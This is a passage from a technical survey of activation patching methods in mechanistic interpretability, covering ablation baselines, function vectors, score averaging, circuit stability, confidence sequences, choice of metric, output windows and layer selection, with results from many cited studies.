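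*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), however, found no difference between replacement values. The study used prompts that teach a model to add one to every sum, then ablated the heads responsible. The model went back to ordinary addition on 100% of the examples, whether the replacement was zeros, a mean over 100 ordinary additions, or values specific to each prompt. When the effect is that large, the choice of replacement value can make little difference.

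### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose searching for the best constant instead of computing a mean:

a* = the value of a that minimises E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

M(X) is the network's normal output on input X, M(X, a) is its output with the component fixed at a, and L is the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Gradient descent starting from the mean gives a*.

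The ReLU example shows why the mean may not be the best choice. Suppose the unit receives −2 on half of all inputs and +2 on the other half, so its normal outputs are 0 and 2, and the loss is squared error. Fixing the unit's input at the mean, 0, always gives an output of 0, so the squared errors are 0 and 4 and the average loss is 2. Resampling gives the right output half the time and is off by 2 otherwise, so its average loss is also 2. Fixing the input at 1 gives an output of 1 and a loss of 1 on every input. With squared error, the mean is the best constant if the later layers respond linearly to the component, but it can be arbitrarily bad if they don't.

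No replacement that ignores the current input can have a lower expected loss than the optimal constant. The expected loss from a random replacement is an average of the losses from the constants it might draw, and an average can't be lower than the lowest value in it.

Li and Janson were motivated by two kinds of damage that ablation does. Deletion removes information the network needs, and spoofing inserts misleading information. Suppose a network must choose between two labels and relies entirely on one component. If the component conveys nothing, the network should give each label a probability of 0.5, for a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. If the component instead takes its value from an input with the other label, the network gives the wrong label a probability of 1 and the loss is infinite, though only 0.69 of it is due to the missing information.

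The table compares six replacements for every attention head and MLP block in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task. The matched counterfactual is the same prompt with random new names. The last column shows how closely each method's ranking of components agrees with the ranking from matched counterfactuals.

| Replacement | Mean increase in loss | Optimal ablation's loss as a share of this one (median component) | Rank correlation with matched counterfactual |
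|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Random resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean over counterfactuals | 0.0412 | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Matched counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

Li and Janson's reasoning implies that spoofing accounts for about two thirds of the damage from mean ablation of the median component. For circuits with 1,000 connections, loss under optimal ablation was 32% lower than under matched counterfactuals, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling.

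A lower loss isn't necessarily more accurate, though. Li and Janson acknowledge that the chosen constants may activate mechanisms the network doesn't normally use for the task, but they think this is unlikely on complex tasks because spare mechanisms would waste the network's capacity. The planted pathways that DAS exploited are a reason to be more cautious about anything an optimiser finds. A constant is safer than a DAS direction in one respect, since it can't carry information about the current input. But testing a circuit involves tuning constants for everything outside it at once, which gives the optimiser much more freedom than tuning a constant for a single component.

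### Function vectors

Researchers sometimes use a mean activation because they want to study what many prompts have in common. For example, a language model can identify the task in "hot → cold, big → small, clean →" as giving opposites. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd and colleagues (2023) looked for the attention heads that carry information about the task, separately from the words in any one prompt.

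1. For each task, they average each head's output over many correct prompts.
2. They build corrupted prompts in which the examples no longer follow a rule, such as "house → cold, eagle → small, clean →".
3. They patch a head's mean output into a corrupted prompt and record how much the probability of the right answer ("dirty") rises.
4. They average this rise over corrupted prompts and tasks, which gives the head's average indirect effect.
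5. They take the heads with the largest effects and add up their mean outputs for one task. The sum is the function vector for that task.

The procedure averages activations over the source prompts of one task, then averages effects over recipient prompts and tasks. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) uses the same scheme with 37 tasks and 100 prompts per task. Adding a function vector to the residual stream can make a model perform the task without correct examples, but this does not by itself show that the vector represents the concept of an opposite.

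Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, tested this interpretation. They expressed seven concepts, including opposites, synonyms and plurals, in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. They wrote 50 prompts for each concept in each format and ran them on two Llama 3.1 and two Qwen 2.5 models. They averaged the indirect effects over all three formats, so a head had to have an effect across formats to score well.

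The selected heads carried different content in different formats. For the same concept, function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal, meaning they pointed in almost unrelated directions. Vectors from the same type of format were very similar whatever the concept, with a mean cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B. The use of different heads for different formats doesn't explain this, because three heads in that model were among the top ten for every format, and their outputs were also nearly orthogonal across formats.

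Opiełka and colleagues also ranked heads by how consistently their outputs grouped prompts by concept, regardless of format. In each of the four models, the top five heads in this ranking included none of the five with the largest causal effects. The two top-20 lists shared between zero and four heads.

This difference changed the vectors' effects. One prompt mixed examples of opposites with French translations and ended with "salty". The function vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The one from French prompts instead raised the probability of the opening fragments of French words for "sweet", and the one from multiple-choice prompts raised that of an opening bracket by 53 points. Vectors from the consistent heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 35 to 54 points, whichever format they came from. However, those heads had little effect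 when the prompt contained no usable examples of the task.

Although most of a function vector is specific to one prompt format, later layers can use some of it in another. When Opiełka and colleagues patched mean activations from multiple-choice prompts into corrupted English questions, the best head raised the probability of the right answer by 0.23 on average. In the opposite direction, the best head raised it by only 0.02. A large average effect shows that a head matters in many settings, but researchers have to compare its activations across those settings to find out whether it does the same thing in each.

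### Averaging normalised scores

The order of averaging matters for scores as well as activations. Normalised recovery is the gain from a patch divided by the gap between the clean and corrupted outputs, and researchers can average over prompt pairs before or after dividing.

Suppose one pair has a gap of 10 and the patch gains 8, so recovery is 0.8. A second pair has a gap of only 0.5, and the patch moves the output by 0.5 in the wrong direction, so recovery is −1. The mean of the two ratios is −0.1, but dividing the total gain by the total gap gives 7.5 / 10.5, or about 0.71. The same patch appears slightly harmful when the ratios are averaged, but appears to restore most of the behaviour when the totals are used.

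The ratio of sums is a mean of the individual recoveries weighted by each pair's gap, so pairs on which the network barely distinguishes the clean prompt from the corrupted one have little influence. But a few pairs with very large gaps can dominate it, and gaps of opposite sign can cancel in the denominator. The mean of ratios weights every pair equally, which is reasonable only if every gap is well above zero.

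This problem also affects published scores. *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) reports negative values on a gap-based score for one of its circuits and attributes them to an unstable denominator rather than to a failure of the circuit.

Clipping each recovery to the range from 0 to 1 before averaging gives a third value for the two pairs, (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.4. This stops a pair with a tiny gap from dominating the average, but it also hides real harm (recovery below 0) and overshoot (recovery above 1).

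Li and Janson's comparison contains a larger example. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 89% of the loss from matched counterfactuals, but the ratio of the mean losses (0.0035 to 0.0296) was only 12%. The figures differ because the two methods nearly agree on a typical component but differ enormously on a few, which account for most of the total loss. Reporting the raw gains and gaps alongside any ratio would let readers see this.

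### How much circuits change with the sample

Any of these averages still has a sampling error, and Méloux and colleagues measured how much this error changes the resulting circuits. Researchers build a circuit by keeping the connections with the highest average scores, so a small change in a score near the cutoff can add or remove a connection.

They used GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and the instruction-tuned version of that Llama model. The tasks were indirect objects, subject-verb agreement, and the one about wars that end in a later year. They rebuilt the circuits after each of these changes:

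- drawing 100 new datasets from the original one with replacement, a procedure called the bootstrap, so that some examples appear several times and others not at all;
- generating new datasets of the same kind, or paraphrasing the prompts;
- adding noise of different strengths to the token embeddings;
- changing the method, for example by taking the median score instead of the sum, patching in a mean instead of a corrupted activation, or using a different gradient-based estimate.

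To compare two circuits, they used the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections the two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one. They also measured circuit error, the fraction of inputs on which the circuit and the full network give different answers.

| Change to the data | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap | 0.561 | 0.440 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 |
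| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

For two circuits of 20 connections each, an index of 0.561 means they share about 14. Oddly, reusing the original examples with the bootstrap changed the circuits more than generating new ones did. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the general mechanism is robust to rewording while individual connections fluctuate with sampling noise. But comparing the rows is risky because the circuit errors also differ. For Llama-3.2-1B on indirect objects, the mean error was 0.66 with the bootstrap and 0.15 with new datasets. Sampling noise alone is unlikely to produce such a large and consistent difference, so something else about the circuits or datasets probably differed.

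The averages also hide a large difference between models. With the bootstrap, GPT-2 small had an index of 0.67 on indirect objects and 1.00 on agreement, with circuit errors of 0.11 and 0.08. The Llama models had indices of 0.34 to 0.39 on indirect objects, and their circuits disagreed with the full network on about two thirds of the inputs. It isn't surprising that circuits this inaccurate differ from each other. These results are stronger evidence that the circuit-finding procedure works poorly on Llama than that Llama lacks a stable mechanism.

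Changing the method could alter a circuit even more. In the instruction-tuned Llama model, Méloux and colleagues compared two circuits for the task about years, one found with summed scores and mean activations and the other with median scores and corrupted activations. The circuits had 28 and 10 connections, and their index of 0.086 means they shared only three. Yet their errors were almost the same (0.19 and 0.20). The index was low partly because the circuits differed in size. Even if the larger circuit had contained all of the smaller one, the index would have been only 0.36.

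Circuits for the same task seem to share a more stable core of connections, even when they are built with many different combinations of settings. Across 330 such circuits in GPT-2 small, only 464 of the 32,491 possible connections appeared. The most common connection was in 92% of the circuits, and 94 connections were in at least 30%.

Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report the mean Jaccard index and the variation in circuit error over at least 100 bootstrap datasets. They tentatively suggest a minimum index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable. Of the eight combinations of model and task in their detailed bootstrap results, only GPT-2 small on the agreement task meets that minimum. Meeting it wouldn't show that a circuit is correct, because a biased method can return the same wrong circuit every time. They also recommend justifying each setting, disclosing when a mechanism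 appears only under particular settings, and using more than one kind of corruption.

### Confidence intervals that allow early stopping

Researchers usually express sampling error with a confidence interval, but ordinary intervals assume that the researcher fixed the number of samples in advance. Researchers often check the results after 100 prompts, then after 500, and stop when the answer seems clear. Each check is another chance to mistake random variation for a clear answer. An interval that misses the true value 5% of the time at any one sample size can miss it much more often at the size where the researcher stops.

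*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this with confidence sequences. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval after every sample, and with at least 95% probability all of these intervals contain the true mean. The researcher can therefore stop sampling at any time, for any reason.

The simplest version works for independent scores between 0 and 1. With a fixed number of samples n and an allowed error probability δ, the true mean lies within √(log(2/δ) / 2n) of the sample mean with probability at least 1 − δ. To allow for repeated looks, Asiaee divides δ among all possible sample sizes, giving size n the share

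δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These shares add up to δ, so the chance of an error at any sample size is still at most δ, but the interval is wider. After 2,000 samples at 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.070 instead of 0.030.

A more efficient version tests each possible value m of the mean with an imaginary betting game. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets on whether the next score will be above or below m. If m is the true mean, the game is fair, and the probability that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The 95% interval consists of all the values of m against which the gambler hasn't yet reached 20 units. When the scores vary little, the gambler reaches 20 units quickly against wrong values, so the interval shrinks fast.

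Asiaee applied both versions to sets of attention heads in GPT-2 small on the indirect object task, restoring their clean activations in corrupted runs. Each prompt pair's score was its recovery, clipped to between 0 and 1.

| Heads restored | Estimated recovery | Samples to confirm at least 0.90 (simple / betting) | Samples to confirm at least 0.95 (betting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | over 2,000 / 110 | 840 |
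| 7 | 0.959 | over 2,000 / 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 1,875 / 102 | 357 |

The betting margin after 2,000 samples was about 0.005, so the extra protection has little downside for these circuits. With the simple version, 2,000 samples were not enough to confirm a recovery of 0.95 for any of the circuits.

Two common practices need further corrections. Researchers who test many components and report the best one should divide δ by the number tested, which for all 144 heads in GPT-2 small means an error probability of about 0.00035 each. Researchers who oversample interventions that seem likely to fail should weight those results down in proportion to the oversampling. Otherwise the average will overrepresent failures relative to the population they meant to study.

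The guarantee covers only the score and the distribution that the researcher specified. In another experiment, Asiaee compressed a layer of a digit classifier and tested whether the smaller network still matched the original when randomly chosen hidden values came from a different image. One compressed version agreed with the original 98.4% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 55.9% of the time when the chance was 50%.

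## Choosing the output window and the metric

The measured effect of a patch also depends on how the researcher scores the output. A network produces new logits for every token it generates, so the researcher must choose how many output tokens to include (the output window) and how to turn their logits into a single number (the metric).

### Five metrics for a single token

Suppose the right next word is "Mary" and the main alternative is "John". The usual metrics are:

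- probability: P(Mary);
- log probability: log P(Mary), using the natural logarithm;
- logit difference: logit(Mary) − logit(John);
- KL divergence from the clean output: the sum over all tokens t of P_clean(t) · log(P_clean(t) / P(t)), which is 0 if the two outputs are identical;
- top-k accuracy: whether "Mary" is among the k highest-scoring tokens, usually with k = 1.

We can compare the metrics in a hypothetical case where "Mary" and "John" are the only two tokens, the clean logit difference is +4, and each patch in a series raises the logit difference by 2.

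| Logit difference | Probability of "Mary" | Log probability | KL divergence | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.02 | −4.02 | 3.86 | John |
| −2 | 0.12 | −2.13 | 2.00 | John |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0.60 | tie |
| +2 | 0.88 | −0.13 | 0.07 | Mary |
| +4 | 0.98 | −0.02 | 0 | Mary |

The four steps are equal in logit difference, but they add about 10, 38, 38 and 10 percentage points of probability. A component that acts near the point where the two names are tied therefore looks almost four times as important as an identical component that acts further away. Accuracy has the same problem in extreme form, because it changes only at the tie. Log probability treats the early steps fairly evenly but then saturates, and the last step adds only 0.11.

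Heimersheim and Nanda show the same distortions in a real patching experiment on GPT-2 medium, with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower's city. The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15. Its probability jumps around layer 17, where the logit difference rises only modestly. Its log probability barely changes after that layer. Someone who looked at only one of these metrics could easily pick the wrong layer as decisive.

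They consider logit difference the most natural unit for a transformer because each component adds a vector to the residual stream, and the logit difference is close to a linear function of that stream. A head that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 adds 1 to the logit difference regardless of what the other components do, but its effect on the probability depends on the starting probability.

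Logit difference misses some effects too. It ignores components that raise "Mary" and "John" equally, which is useful for studying how the network chooses between the names, but not for studying how it predicts that a name should come next. It also ignores every other token, so a patch could make "the" the most likely next word without changing the score. As with the landmarks, a patch that only suppresses the wrong answer can look like a partial success.

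Log probability and probability respond to the other tokens, but they can't distinguish a patch that promotes "Mary" from one that suppresses competing tokens. KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so it picks up unanticipated changes, but also unimportant ones, such as a shift from "the" to "a". It also counts every departure from the clean output as a loss, even when a patch raises the probability of the right answer above its level in the clean run. Faithfulness scores for circuits are usually ratios built from one of these metrics, so the same distortions affect them.

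### Components that one metric misses

In their 2023 experiments, Zhang and Nanda also scored the same patches in several ways.

The paper's clearest example is a pair of attention heads in GPT-2 small that lower the score of the right name in the indirect object task. When the prompts were corrupted by changing the repeated name, patching detected both heads with logit difference and with KL divergence, but only one with probability. The average probability of the right name in the corrupted runs was 0.03, so no patch could lower it by more than that, and a head had to lower it by at least 0.027 to count as detected. The missed head lowered it by 0.022, almost three quarters of the probability that remained.

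Replacing all three names with unrelated ones reduced the probability of the right name to 0.0005. Both heads were then undetectable with probability but still detectable with logit difference. The problem is specific to denoising, where the right answer starts out improbable. In a clean run, disabling a harmful head should raise the probability, which usually has some room to rise.

The metric also affected where factual recall seemed to happen in GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda patched MLP outputs at each token of the subject's name and added up the effects over layers. They then divided the total for the last token by the total for the middle tokens.

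| Corruption | Ratio with probability | Ratio with logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Matched replacement | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With matched replacement, the subject's last token scores higher on both metrics, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the metric. With noise, the metric determines which tokens score higher. This matters because Meng and colleagues used noise and probability when they concluded that this token is especially important. The 0.77 isn't strong evidence against their conclusion, though, because Zhang and Nanda had to take a wrong answer from the matched prompt to compute the logit difference for noise.

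They recommended logit difference, mainly because probability can hide harmful components, and considered KL divergence a reasonable alternative for finding circuits. Heimersheim and Nanda agree about logit difference, but advise computing several metrics, since an extra one takes very little computation compared with running the network, and agreement among them is stronger evidence than any one alone. They consider the choice of metric most important in exploratory work, where many components each make a small contribution and a yes-or-no metric can overstate the importance of whichever one happens to push the result over the threshold. Accuracy can be a good choice for confirming an already proposed circuit, because the question is then whether the circuit produces the right answer.

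### More than one right or wrong answer

Logit difference needs one right token and one wrong token, and many tasks don't fit that description. After "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17", any number above 45 is acceptable. *Beyond Patching* (2026) scores such prompts by adding up the probabilities of all the acceptable numbers and subtracting those of all the others:

PD = Σ P(y) for y > 45 − Σ P(y) for y ≤ 45

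This score always lies between −1 and 1, which makes prompts easier to compare, but it is still a probability and has the same distortion near the middle.

When there are several wrong answers, a researcher can subtract their mean logit from the right answer's logit. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) applies this method to ten levels of confidence, such as "highly likely". It takes the logit of the level that the network originally chose and subtracts the mean logit of the other nine. The mean gives implausible alternatives as much weight as plausible ones. Lowering the logit of one implausible alternative by 9 raises the score by 1, even though it hardly changes the network's choice. The study also reports how often a patch changes the top token, which helps to catch such cases. *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) combines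 a relative logit score with a check of whether the right option has the highest logit of the four.

Some researchers score an activation inside the network instead of the output. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026), which studies how models assemble a word from its pieces, copies activations from a successful run into a failed one. It then measures how similar a late activation becomes to the network's usual representation of the word. This makes sense when studying the representation itself, but it doesn't show that later layers use it. *Weight Patching* (2026) compared an internal score of this kind with KL divergence over the output vocabulary. On one task in Llama-3.1-8B, the two scores gave nearly identical maps of the important heads and neurons.

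### Answers longer than one token

Sun (2025) observed in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* that almost all work in mechanistic interpretability dealt with tasks with single-token answers. Some studies score fewer tokens than they could. *Reason to Rote* (2025), for example, scores only the first answer token because it identifies that token as the point where the model shifts from memorisation to generalisation.

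The first token can be useless in other tasks. Suppose a patch changes a network's answer from 20 to 25, and the tokenizer splits numbers into digits. Both answers start with "2", so a score based on the first token would miss the change.

Sun proposed two ways to extend patching to answers of n tokens. Let P be the output distribution of the ordinary network, P′ that of the patched network, p the prompt, and t*₁ to t*ₙ the tokens of the expected answer. Next-token patching adds up the KL divergence at each position, always giving both networks the expected answer up to that point:

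NextToken = KL(P(t₁ | p) ‖ P′(t₁ | p)) + Σᵢ₌₂ⁿ KL(P(tᵢ | p, t*₁…t*ᵢ₋₁) ‖ P′(tᵢ | p, t*₁…t*ᵢ₋₁))

Joint-token patching compares the probabilities of whole sequences:

JointToken = KL(P(t₁…tₙ | p) ‖ P′(t₁…tₙ | p))

For two tokens, this is equal to

KL(P(t₁ | p) ‖ P′(t₁ | p)) + E[KL(P(t₂ | p, t₁) ‖ P′(t₂ | p, t₁))]

where the expectation E is over the first tokens that the ordinary network might write. Suppose it writes "1" with probability 0.6 and "2" with probability 0.4, and the expected answer starts with "1". If the patch causes a divergence of 0.1 in the second token after "1" but 1.0 after "2", the second term is 0.1 in next-token patching and 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.46 in joint-token patching.

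The joint version captures how the tokens depend on each other, but it quickly requires too much computation to calculate exactly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the third token alone has 2.5 billion possible beginnings, so researchers have to estimate the expectation by sampling. Sun used the next-token version to study addition in Gemma-2-2B, with numbers of up to eight digits. Both versions give little weight to text that only the patched network would write, because next-token patching fixes the beginning and joint-token patching weights each possible beginning by its probability under the ordinary network.

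### Scoring whole answers

Supplying a fixed answer and recording the probability of each token in turn is called teacher forcing. Niu, Zhu and Che (2026), in *Inside VLM Chart Reading*, used it to score complete numbers in a study of how two vision-language models read bar charts. They made pairs of charts that differed in one respect, such as the height of a bar, and copied activations from the original chart's run into the run on the altered chart. The score of an answer a with T tokens, given a chart x and a question q, was its log probability:

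S(a) = Σₜ₌₁ᵀ log P(aₜ | x, q, a₁…aₜ₋₁)

They then calculated the margin between the two charts' correct answers, S(original answer) − S(altered answer), in the original, altered and patched runs. They computed normalised recovery from these three margins.

If the answers are 20 and 25 and each digit is a token, the probability of the shared "2" cancels out of the margin. The margin then depends only on how much more likely the network makes "0" than "5" after the "2". A score based only on the first token can't distinguish the two answers.

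The results fit what one would expect from reading a chart. Copying activations from around the top of the bar, where the height had changed, gave a mean recovery of 0.78 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 0.94 in InternVL3.5-8B. Copying from the unchanged body of the bar gave 0.33 and 0.49, respectively.

Every extra token lowers an answer's log probability, so whole-answer scores favor short answers. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) therefore divides each answer's log probability by its number of tokens. This makes long and short answers easier to compare, but the score is no longer the answer's log probability, and a change in one decisive token affects the score less in a longer answer. A fixed length penalty does little harm to a recovery score like the one for the charts, because the same two answers appear in all three margins and the penalty cancels.

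The same approach works for much longer responses. *Alignment is Localized* (2025) measures how the difference in log probability between a preferred completion and a rejected one changes when one layer's activations come from a different version of the model (before or after fine-tuning). Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, choose components by their effects on contrasting long responses, such as an answer in verse and one in prose. But most tokens in a long response may have little to do with the behaviour under study.

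Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, reduced this problem by measuring only at selected positions. They studied steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its residual stream, and asked which connections carry the effect. They supplied a complete steered response and compared the top tokens of the steered and unsteered networks at each position. They skipped positions where the two tokens matched. At the others, they used the logit difference between the two tokens as the metric and used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each connection. They then averaged these estimates over the response.

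The supplied text still influences the result. If it contains the opening of a response in verse, both networks are likely to continue in verse, so the measured effect on later tokens can be much smaller than the effect on the opening. Cheng and colleagues repeated the procedure with the unsteered response as the supplied text, which measures how patching moves the network away from steered behaviour instead of towards it.

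### When the patched network writes freely

Under teacher forcing, the patched network reads the supplied answer at every step, even where it would have written something else. When the network writes freely, it reads its own output, so one different token can change everything after it. If a patch gives each token a 2% chance of differing from what the network would otherwise have written, the chance that a 100-token answer stays the same is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. An effect that looks negligible on one token can therefore change most long answers, although many of the changes may only affect the wording.

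Free text is also harder to score. *Activation Steering in Generative Settings via Contrastive Causal Mediation Analysis*, an earlier workshop paper by Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, points out that judgements by people or another language model are costly and give only coarse feedback about an intervention. Arithmetic problems avoid this difficulty because a program can check the final number.

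Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, used such problems to study chain of thought, the working that a model writes before its answer. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 1,319 school mathematics problems, once with an instruction to reason step by step and once with an instruction to give only the final number. They then copied the residual stream at a single token of the written working into the last prompt token of the answer-only run, at the same layer, and let the model continue by itself.

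Without a patch, Llama solved 84.6% of the problems with written working and 8.7% without it. Qwen solved 89.2% with working and 19.8% without it. For more than 99% of the problems, at least one patch led to the right answer. That figure means little by itself, because Mehrafarin and colleagues made a very large number of attempts per problem, trying every token of the working at about half the layers. The average success rates of individual patches are more informative.

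| Where the copied state came from | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 19.6% | 24.9% |
| Middle layers | 31.4% | 27.9% |
| Late layers | 30.0% | 33.8% |
| First quarter of the working | 33.6% | 36.0% |
| Last quarter of the working | 22.0% | 23.2% |
| Verbs | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| People and things in the problem | 36.1% | 39.6% |
| Results of calculations | 19.2% | 11.9% |
| Numbers that go into calculations | 13.2% | 11.5% |

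Surprisingly, verbs work much better than the results of calculations. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that the model stores much of the information it needs to solve a problem in its representation of the wider context. But the patch also changed the kind of answer the model wrote. In Llama, patches succeeded 62.5% of the time when the model wrote out its full reasoning, 51.8% when it wrote mostly equations, and 36.6% when it abbreviated its reasoning. When the patched model just gave a number, as instructed, only 10.8% succeeded, barely better than the 8.7% without any patch.

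Many patches may therefore succeed because they get the model to work through the problem even though it was told not to. The full question is still in the prompt, so the patch doesn't have to supply any part of the solution. Based on the published rates, the model wrote out some working in roughly 90% of the successes with patches from the first quarter of the original working, and in about two thirds of those with patches from the last quarter. Copied numbers mostly led to short answers, while copied verbs led to full reasoning in 30.4% of cases.

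Mehrafarin and colleagues tested whether the content of the copied state matters. In about 65,000 successful patches in Llama, they replaced the copied vectors with random ones of the same length, and only 20.7% still succeeded. Disruption alone therefore can't explain most of the successes, but the copied vectors might carry only a general instruction to reason step by step. Copying a state from the working for a different problem would better test whether the successful patches carry part of the solution.

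They also measured the immediate effect of each patch on one token. If p is the probability of the model's original answer token before the patch and p̃ its probability afterwards, the patch effect is

PE = (p − p̃) / p̃

A fall in the probability of the original answer from 0.90 to 0.05 gives an effect of 17. The score has no upper limit, so the reported value is its logarithm, which for large effects is nearly the same as the drop in log probability. In Llama, this value was high for every type of token, though smaller for numbers, and highest in the middle and late layers. A high value only means that the model has moved away from its original answer. The score is the same whether it moved to the right answer, another wrong one or the first word of an explanation.

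### Changing the window

Mehrafarin and colleagues also varied the window directly by limiting how many tokens Llama could write after a patch. For each quarter of the working, they searched for the combinations of token position and layer where patching led Llama to solve the most problems.

When outputs were limited to fewer than 25 tokens, the model had little room to reason, and states from the last quarter of the working did best, but reaching that level of success required trying at least 50 locations. With two longer limits, the best single location in the first quarter solved 71% and 80% of the problems, while no single location in the other quarters solved more than 24%. A researcher would therefore conclude that the useful information is near the end of the working if they scored only short outputs, but near the beginning if they allowed long ones.

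The 80% is close to the 84.6% that Llama solved when it was free to reason from the start. One early location that works for so many different problems probably carries something they have in common, such as the decision to write out the steps. Longer windows include more of a patch's effects, but they aren't necessarily more accurate, because they also give the network more opportunity to solve the problem by itself. This is also a reason to check the window of any method that combines effects on many later tokens, such as the Jacobian lens.

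The format of the answer can matter as well. In *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2026) trained versions of GPT-2 to reason by feeding hidden states back into the network instead of writing out their steps. They trained one model on math problems with two answer options and another on the same problems with open-ended answers. At several points in training, they replaced all the reasoning states with random noise of the same size and counted how often the final answer changed.

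When models chose between two options, the share of changed answers fell from 31.6% to 10.1% over training. When answers were open-ended, it rose from 64.1% to 87.4%. The levels aren't directly comparable, because a network that picks one of two options at random will repeat its original choice half the time. The opposite trends are stronger evidence that the answer format matters, but they come from separately trained models, so Jin and colleagues don't attribute them to the format alone.

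They also found a small effect that the share of changed answers did not show. On a different task with two options, replacing the states changed none of the answers near the end of training. But in 68 problems they examined more closely, the same replacement lowered the log-probability margin of the chosen answer by a median of 0.20, which cuts the odds in its favour by about 18%.

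## Choosing the layer and position

A patch to the residual stream needs both a layer and a token position, and the effect of one choice depends on the other. In the landmark prompts, with the Eiffel Tower as the source, if we copy the vectors at all the landmark's tokens before the first layer, the rest of the run becomes identical to the clean run, because those tokens were the only difference. If we copy the vector at the last token after the final layer, we've copied the output itself. The opposite combinations do nothing, because the last token ("in") has the same vector in both runs before the first layer, and nothing uses the landmark's vectors after the final layer.

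| Recovery from patching | Before the first layer | After the final layer |
|---|---|---|
| The landmark's tokens | 1 | 0 |
| The last token | 0 | 1 |

These four values would be the same in a network with random weights, so we can't learn from them how the network recalls a city. The results from the layers in between are informative, because attention heads there carry information from the landmark to later tokens. As they do, the position where a patch is effective moves towards the end of the prompt.

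Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, measures when information leaves a token in 22 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each model gets two questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess mainly a hobby?" Armstrong fixes the first answer as "Yes" or "No", so that the two conversations differ in exactly one token, and measures how much this changes the log-odds of "Yes" on the second question. Armstrong then takes the difference between the two residual streams at that token, adds it to the "No" conversation at one of 13 layers, and calculates what share of the whole effect this reproduces.

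The share of the effect captured by patching the answer token is 1 before the first layer and falls as attention copies information about the answer to later tokens. In the Qwen models, it stays near 1 through the first 35–65% of the network and then drops steeply. In Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Mistral, it begins to fall after 15–30% and declines gradually. For example, it falls from at least 0.9 to at most 0.1 between layers 15 and 27 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, but between layers 4 and 20 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. A patch to the answer token at layer 10 would capture nearly the whole effect in Qwen2.5-7B but miss part of it in Llama-3.1-8B.

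A share near 1 at layer 10 means that almost no information has moved from the answer to later tokens by that layer, so replacing the answer's vector there still changes nearly everything they will receive from it. The share can be this high even if layer 10 does nothing important, and ranking layers by it would tend to favor the earliest ones. The drop in the share between two layers is better evidence of where the information moves.

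Choosing a position is harder when the prompts differ in more than one place. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (Wang, 2026) studied prompts that redefine a word, such as "In this game, small means big", and then ask for a synonym of "small". The model should answer "big", but the usual meaning favours "tiny". The source prompt replaces both occurrences of "small" with a neutral word. At layer 3 of Qwen2.5-1.5B, patching only the first occurrence gave a mean recovery of −2.46, patching only the second gave −2.35, and patching both gave 0.89. This makes sense, because changing only one occurrence so early is almost like defining one word and asking about another. Also patching "big" in the definition raised recovery to 0.99, although that token is the same in both prompts.

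### Patching several layers together

Patching a single MLP layer often has too little effect to stand out, so Meng and colleagues restored several neighbouring layers at once. Zhang and Nanda tested how this affects the result for factual recall in GPT-2 XL by comparing the effect of restoring a window of layers with the summed effects of restoring each layer separately.

Patching a window of adjacent layers together generally gave a higher peak effect than patching each layer separately and summing the effects. With noise as the corruption and probability as the score, the window's peak was 1.40 times the summed peak for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. Patching one layer at a time gave only a weak peak, at layer 15. Across other scores and types of corruption, the window's peak was typically at least 20% higher than the summed peak.

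Zhang and Nanda suggest two reasons why restoring a window of adjacent layers can have a larger effect than restoring a single layer. When only one layer is restored, its neighbours can still add corrupted information, and restoring them too prevents this. The layers may also perform a step together that none of them can perform alone. A third possibility is that later layers compensate for a change to a single layer, which would hide some of its effect.

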